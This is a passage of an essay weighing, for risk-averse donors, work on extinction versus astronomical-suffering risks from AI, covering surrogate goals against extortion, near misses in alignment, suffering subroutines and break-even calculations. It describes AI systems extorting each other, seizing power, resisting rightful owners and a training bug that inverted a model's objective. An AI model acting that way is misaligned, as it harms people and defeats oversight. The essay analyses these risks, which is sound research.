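The argument also depends on how much of the future a carried-out threat would ruin. If an AI war devastated one region and left the rest flourishing, the terrible future in the earlier three-outcome example might be worth 50 instead of −100. Extinction would then be the worst outcome, as with a mild tyranny, and with r(x) = x² the cautious donor would value preventing the war only slightly more than the risk-neutral donor would.

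Neglect could make up for some of the difference in probability. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* asked for $400,000 to support the Center's expansion in 2026, a small sum for an organisation central to the field. If each doubling of spending achieves a similar proportional cut in risk, an extra dollar would achieve 150 times the proportional cut in a field with 1/150th of the money. That assumes the field has useful projects to fund. The Center says that limited capacity holds back its work on safe Pareto improvements, but one researcher commenting on its agenda reported putting other work first because they lacked good enough ways to make progress, and asked for a list of concrete scenarios in which these methods would help.

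DiGiovanni also expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any help. If they would do so nine times in ten, present work can affect only the remaining tenth of the risk. He thinks the problem is still worth working on now because early mistakes could remove the option. As a precaution, developers might forbid an AI system to change its goals without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed all humans, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. An exception for that case would have little downside, so even a small chance of needing it could justify adding it.

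### Can anyone tell whether the work helps?

A donor may accept these estimates and still doubt that anyone can judge a project's effect on events decades away. The guide answers that if the world may soon enter a lasting state, such as one dominated by AI systems with fixed goals, people need to predict only the near term. They could then try to steer the world towards a state less prone to s-risks. Otherwise, they can prepare later generations, who will know more, to act. The guide acknowledges that it may be very hard to tell which lasting states are safer.

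Researchers connected with the Center have taken this doubt further. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé develop rules for ignoring any consequences of an action that nobody can assess and choosing based on the others. They argue that this favours helping people in the near term over trying to improve the far future. The main objection is that such rules can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Even a donor who greatly fears AI conflict has little reason to fund work on it if she accepts the rules despite this objection.

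The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* included research on when interventions reliably reduce s-risk. Its annual review for that year says this research should help evaluate whether the Center's own projects could make things worse. This is sensible, but it also means that the Center does not yet claim to know when interventions reliably reduce s-risk. Donors can currently check only intermediate results, such as whether a model treats a harmless threat like a real one.

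### Could the work make threats more likely?

Surrogate goals could backfire by changing what the systems that use them demand. Suppose a system would demand half of a resource if it knew its rival had no surrogate goal, but demands 60 per cent because it expects any conflict to be harmless. If the rival has no surrogate goal, the higher demand makes a real war more likely. DiGiovanni therefore considers requiring a system to make the same demands it would have made if it had known the other side would not take part, but he hasn't settled whether this condition is necessary.

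Harmless threats may also attract more people to extortion, since someone who would never threaten torture might threaten to burn money. Suffering would still fall, but the target would face more demands. The target could partly address this by giving in only to harmless threats that are at least as burdensome to the threatener as the real threats they replace, counting moral reluctance as part of the burden. That reluctance would be hard to estimate in a person, and harder in an AI system.

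A more general worry is that papers explaining that compassionate agents are vulnerable to extortion may give malicious people the idea, or become training data for AI systems. But economists and strategists have published analyses of blackmail since at least 1960, and an AI system capable of bargaining over planets would presumably work out the idea for itself. The danger is greater with less capable systems and with people who would not otherwise have thought of using AI for extortion.

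Researchers can reduce that danger by choosing what to study and publish. DiGiovanni plans to look for narrow, unmistakable errors in how models reason about commitments and to avoid broad changes to their bargaining behaviour, which could have harmful side effects. He also plans by default to keep a benchmark of research ability within the Center, because companies could use it to improve their models' general reasoning. Researchers can test a defence without a plan for mass suffering, as in the experiment on surrogate goals, which used ordinary threats such as a rumour about a restaurant.

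## AI alignment, which may serve both goals

Surrogate goals would limit the harm from one kind of failure, in which AI systems threaten each other. Alignment research deals with the wider problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. An advanced AI system that nobody could control might kill everyone, or it might keep people alive in a terrible state. Both dangers would shrink if developers knew how to control such systems. Alignment projects would then serve both goals, so a donor who switched from one goal to the other would have little money to move.

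Kowalczyk and Venkatesh support this reply indirectly. One route to extinction they reject is rushing towards advanced AI, which would also raise the risk of a long miserable future, because an AI system might take power from humanity without causing its extinction. If rushing raises both risks, developing AI more carefully should lower them.

### What an uncontrolled AI would leave behind

The two goals overlap more for AI than for pandemics. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave Earth without a technological civilisation, at least until another species developed one, but an AI system that killed everyone would still exist afterwards. It would probably gather matter and energy on an enormous scale, since more resources help with almost any goal, and it might spread far beyond Earth. Extinction caused by AI could therefore lead to one of the worst futures, with victims who are not human.

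*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes how a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could create suffering without aiming to. It might build "suffering subroutines", the essayist Brian Tomasik's term for programs or robots that work for a larger system and can suffer. Many animals evolved to feel pain, which suggests pain is a simple and effective way to steer behaviour. A superintelligence might make its workers able to feel pain for the same reason.

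The workers might not get happiness in return. Sotala and Gloor cite a psychological theory that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing in fear, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. In a system that assigned each worker a fixed task, fear would be useful but play mostly would not.

The system might also commit what Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". It could simulate people in enough detail to make the simulations conscious, experiment on them to learn about human psychology, and then delete them.

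Both possibilities depend on whether software can suffer, which nobody knows. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, few programs would suffer. If simple algorithms can suffer, an AI system that was indifferent to suffering could create vast amounts of it by accident.

The "cure" in the paper's title is an aligned superintelligence that no rival could overrule. Without one, competition can push a society towards outcomes that none of its members want. Sotala and Gloor use Bostrom's example of a future economy that runs on digital copies of human minds. If anxious minds were more productive than contented ones, firms using anxious minds would drive out the others. An aligned superintelligence could forbid this. It could also accept small losses in its own work to avoid causing suffering, such as by running fewer or less detailed simulations.

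Sotala and Gloor conclude that risks of astronomical suffering are comparable to extinction risks in both severity and probability. In its more recent beginner's guide, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers the worst of these risks much less likely than extinction. The case for alignment does not depend on the higher estimate, because it rests only on the claim that an uncontrolled AI is more likely than a controlled one to cause astronomical suffering.

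### Alignment for people who mainly fear bad outcomes

Lukas Gloor has applied this argument to what he calls downside-focused views, which in practice prioritize making bad outcomes less likely over making good ones more likely. He thinks people with these views have little reason to fund work against extinction from pandemics or nuclear war, because those disasters would set technology back, perhaps permanently, and so make vast suffering in space less likely. An AI catastrophe would instead push technology forward, so failing to prevent one often means failing to prevent astronomical suffering as well.

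Risk aversion can give a donor the same practical priorities as someone with a downside-focused view. Gloor very roughly estimates that a view becomes downside-focused when it gives preventing extreme suffering 100 to 1,000 times as much weight as creating the greatest happiness. In Pettigrew's four-future model, a small change in the probability of the long miserable future counts 10^(5(k − 1)) times as much as an equal change in the probability of the long happy one. This factor is 100 when the exponent k is 1.4 and 1,000 when it is 1.6.

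A moderately cautious donor who accepts Pettigrew's probabilities therefore has as much reason to consider Gloor's argument as someone with suffering-focused ethics does. The factor is much smaller if a good future is fairly likely. In the earlier example with an even chance of a good future, it is 1.8 at an exponent of 2.

Gloor expects alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them. The Center on Long-Term Risk is more doubtful. It argues that solving alignment "does not appear to be sufficient or necessary" to prevent s-risks from AI, and thinks alignment work is unlikely to be robustly good for that purpose.

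Preventing the worst futures may not require alignment, because it could be an easier technical problem. Many researchers think it would be extremely hard to bring the chance of misalignment close to zero. Even if developers cannot make an AI system pursue the right goals overall, they might learn to keep it from being spiteful or carrying out threats. If that system then killed everyone without creating any suffering, alignment would have failed completely, but the result would not be one of the worst futures.

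### Near misses

Alignment may be insufficient partly because of near misses, in which an AI system has almost the right goals but its errors lead to something worse than an AI with unrelated goals would produce. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, but an AI system built to protect people from suffering needs some representation of it in its goals, and a mistake there could make the system cause suffering instead. Tomasik has also warned about this danger.

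This has already happened on a small scale. In work published in 2019, OpenAI researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it learn to produce as much of that text as it could. The harm was trivial. The experiments on insecure code also show that narrow training can make a generally helpful model malicious some of the time. These cases don't show that a much more capable system would fail in the same way, but they are evidence that training can produce the opposite of what was intended, as well as fall short of it.

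Near misses can also come from goals that are slightly wrong rather than reversed. If developers told a superintelligence to create as many happy minds as possible but gave it a slightly wrong account of happiness, it might create vast numbers of minds, many of them miserable. Developers might also decide too early which minds count, and leave out simple digital minds that later turned out to suffer. An AI system with unrelated goals would ignore those minds too, but it might create fewer of them than a system that served human tastes, because people like worlds full of living things. Gloor thinks most near misses would contain no more suffering than an ordinary alignment failure, so he is concerned about a small number of especially bad ones.

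Progress in alignment could make near misses more likely before it makes them less likely. Suppose an AI system ends up with good goals only if training gives it an accurate concept of human welfare and also makes it promote welfare in the right way. Each step succeeds with probability q, and a near miss occurs if the system has the concept but promotes welfare in the wrong way. The probability of a near miss is q × (1 − q). Raising q from 0.2 to 0.4 increases it from 16 to 24 per cent, while raising q from 0.6 to 0.8 reduces it from 24 to 16 per cent. The chance of full success rises from 4 to 16 per cent in the first case and from 36 to 64 per cent in the second. Nobody knows which case is closer to the current state of alignment research.

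One response is to design AI systems so that no likely error can produce an outcome worse than extinction. Gloor and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first alignment researchers, both recommend that developers not try to give early systems a full description of human values. A system with a narrow task, such as helping governments verify a treaty, could still fail disastrously, but it would have no model of human welfare that an error could reverse. Gloor also favours systems that accept correction, because people would have more time to notice a mistake.

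These designs have drawbacks. A system with no model of human welfare may not detect that its plan would hurt people, so it needs closer supervision. A narrow system might also be unable to stop a more ambitious rival. A donor who cares only about extinction could reasonably prefer designs that aim for the full set of human values, while a risk-averse donor has more reason to accept a less ambitious design whose failure would do less harm.

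### Whose intentions the AI serves

An AI system that does exactly what its user intends can still bring about a terrible future if the user's intentions are bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that progress in alignment could give malevolent people control over a powerful technology. Reliable alignment would also protect a would-be tyrant from the risk that his own AI systems would take power.

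Ordinary owners could also cause great suffering, because people often tolerate it when it does them little harm and is out of sight. Sotala and Gloor consider a superintelligence whose developers taught it to care only about humans, or about minds that closely resemble them. It could treat people very well and still fill its factories with programs that suffer. They also consider a superintelligence that counts everyone's happiness equally. Bostrom has estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. If the system took this figure literally, it might build its first spacecraft with suffering subroutines because designing alternatives would take too long.

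Entertainment could be another source of suffering. A player today may kill thousands of simulated opponents in a single computer game. If future opponents could feel pain, a popular game might contain far more suffering minds than players.

Sotala and Gloor also report a more hopeful argument, that people are mostly lazy rather than evil. On this view, they would give up factory farming if meat grown from cells became cheaper, much as machines reduced the demand for forced labour. Another argument is that even if a civilisation devoted only a small part of its resources to minds designed for maximum pleasure, that pleasure could outweigh the suffering others caused by neglect. Sotala and Gloor think these arguments have some force but do not rule out massive future suffering.

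How much this matters to a risk-averse agent depends on the type of bad outcome. Sotala and Gloor distinguish three types: futures with astronomical suffering, futures in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point, and futures in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones across all of time. Only the last type is clearly worse than extinction on a view that adds up happiness and suffering. Careless owners would most naturally produce the first type, in a future that is good for its rulers and bad for a minority.

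But the neglected minds might be the majority. People already slaughter far more animals each year than there are people alive. Suppose each owner's life is worth 1, and each owner relies on digital workers whose lives are each worth −0.01. The total is then negative if each owner has more than a hundred workers. A cautious donor would therefore want to know how many such workers there might be and whether they could suffer, and alignment research answers neither question.

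### A break-even rule

Near misses, tyrants and careless owners could all make the long miserable future more likely, while better control over AI could make it less likely. The calculations below use the values and probabilities in Pettigrew's model to work out how large these effects would have to be to change a donor's decision. The calculations are not his, and his model does not treat AI separately.

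Suppose an alignment project lowers the probability of extinction by a small amount d and raises the probability of the miserable future by m. The rest of the freed probability goes to the happy and middling futures in their existing ratio. With r(x) = x^k, a small change in the chance of doing at least as well as some outcome has a weight proportional to x^(k − 1), where x is the current chance. The chance of avoiding the miserable future is almost 1, the chance of at least the middling future is about 0.99, and the chance of the happy future is 10^-5. If we multiply each change by its weight and the utility at stake, the largest rise in the risk of misery that the donor should accept is approximately:

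m / d = 1.01 × 10^(−5k) + 10^-8 × 0.99^(k − 1)

The first term comes from the happy future and shrinks quickly as the exponent rises. The second comes from the middling future and hardly changes.

| Exponent k | Largest acceptable rise in the risk of misery, per unit of extinction risk removed | The same limit for a project that cuts extinction risk by 10^-5, as a share of the present risk of misery |
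|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10^-5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 4.2 × 10^-8 | 4 in 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10^-8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A project that helps humanity survive without changing what survival is like raises the risk of misery by about 1.0 × 10^-7 per unit of extinction risk removed. This is a hundredth of the risk-neutral donor's limit, but ten times the limit for a donor with an exponent of 2. To fall within her limit, the project must also make misery less likely among the futures in which humanity survives. If the project lowers the probability of extinction by 10^-5, a relative cut of about nine parts in a million in the probability of misery given survival is enough. Pettigrew's ranking of the charities was most fragile when donations also improved the future in this way, and AI alignment is a plausible real example of work that does so.

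These figures treat extinction as a quiet ending, which it might not be if AI caused it. Let x be the chance that an AI system that killed everyone would go on to create misery on the scale of the miserable future. Let y be the extra chance that people whom alignment work saves end up in such a future because of a near miss, a tyrant or careless owners. The net rise in the risk of misery per unit of extinction risk removed is then:

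1.0 × 10^-7 + y − x

A donor with an exponent of 2 should fund the project if x exceeds y by at least about 9 × 10^-8 (one in eleven million). A risk-neutral donor should fund it unless y exceeds x by more than about one in 100,000.

The two donors therefore disagree only if x and y are almost equal. If a donor thinks that one uncontrolled AI system in a thousand would create mass misery, and that alignment would lead to it half as often, she should fund the project at either exponent. If she thinks the two probabilities are the other way round, she should reject it at either exponent. Her attitude to risk matters much less than whether she thinks uncontrolled or imperfectly controlled AI is more likely to lead to mass misery.

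No experiment can currently settle that question. Researchers can measure how often today's models give malicious answers, but they can't infer from this what a far more capable system would do after taking over the world, or what its owners would do if it obeyed them. Both x and y are guesses, and the difference between them is even less certain than either one.

The limits also depend on how likely the donor thinks a very good future is. If she gives the long happy future a one in ten chance instead of one in 100,000, the risk-neutral limit rises to about 0.1 and the limit at an exponent of 2 rises to about 0.01. Near misses and tyrants would then have to be fairly common to count against alignment work. But the limits apply to alignment work as a whole, and a donor can choose projects that are more likely to reduce y.

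### Comparing kinds of safety work

Different kinds of AI safety work have quite different effects on the two risks. The table gives the likely direction of each effect, based on how the work operates, since nobody has measured them.

| Kind of work | Risk of extinction | Risk of the worst futures | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over an AI system's goals | Lower | Uncertain, probably lower if designers guard against the worst errors | Near misses; obedient systems for tyrants |
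| Security against theft | Somewhat lower | Lower | Only the rightful owners have the system, and they may misuse it |
| Limits on who commands the system | Little change | Lower | Slow decisions in a real emergency |
| Slower development | Lower if developers use the time well | Lower if it reduces racing | Careful developers may fall behind careless ones |
| Concern for AI welfare | Little change | Lower where owners would be careless | More minds, some of them miserable |

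Control over an AI system's goals has the largest potential effect on extinction risk and the least certain effect on the worst futures. Even the safest designs carry risks. A system that always accepts correction gives people time to fix a near miss, but it also accepts correction from anyone who seizes control of it. A system trained to refuse help with coups is less useful to a tyrant, but it could misjudge what counts as a coup and resist its rightful owners. Limiting who may change a system's goals would reduce the conflict between keeping it correctable and keeping it from serving a tyrant.

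Security and limits on who can control AI systems are less likely to backfire. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends stronger protection against hackers and better checks and balances inside AI companies, to stop malevolent people from gaining unchecked control. These measures also help prevent extinction, because a thief may run a stolen system without its developer's precautions. They would be useful even if no one solved alignment, and more useful if someone did, because people would have more reason to steal or seize a system that reliably obeys.

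Slower development could reduce both risks by easing competition. The Center argues that racing companies neglect measures against rare disasters because these do little for a system's average performance on profitable tasks. The loss from delay is a tiny share of the possible future, even at Bostrom's figure of 10^14 lives per second. Suppose that, in Pettigrew's model, a one-year delay removes a full year from whichever long future follows. A risk-neutral donor should still accept the delay if it lowers the probability of extinction by about one in a billion. Delay helps only if people use the time well, and careful developers who slow down alone may lose their influence to others.

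Concern for AI welfare addresses what owners are willing to do to the minds they use, which alignment does not. But the Center warns that people who value such minds may create many more of them, and some could have miserable lives. Such concern could also make a near miss worse, because an AI system that learned to care about more kinds of minds could harm more kinds by mistake. People might also hesitate to shut down a dangerous system if they thought it could suffer. Research on which systems can suffer avoids most of these problems, since it informs owners without giving them a reason to create more minds.

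Recent work suggests that researchers think the two goals partly overlap. The experiments on malevolent personas in the Center's 2026 plans are alignment research, although the Center chose the subject because of s-risks. DiGiovanni's agenda on bargaining and the proposals against AI-enabled coups address dangers that would remain even if alignment succeeded.

Sotala and Gloor recommend that people with different values work together on projects that lower at least one of the two risks without raising the other. Gloor expected the best projects for each goal to be much the same as long as researchers did not feel pressed for time. He wrote this before chatbots based on large language models came into wide use, and the condition may no longer hold if developers expect extremely capable systems within a few years. Developers in a hurry will probably concentrate on making their systems work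 at all and neglect measures that only make failures less terrible. A cautious donor will therefore likely find those measures underfunded.
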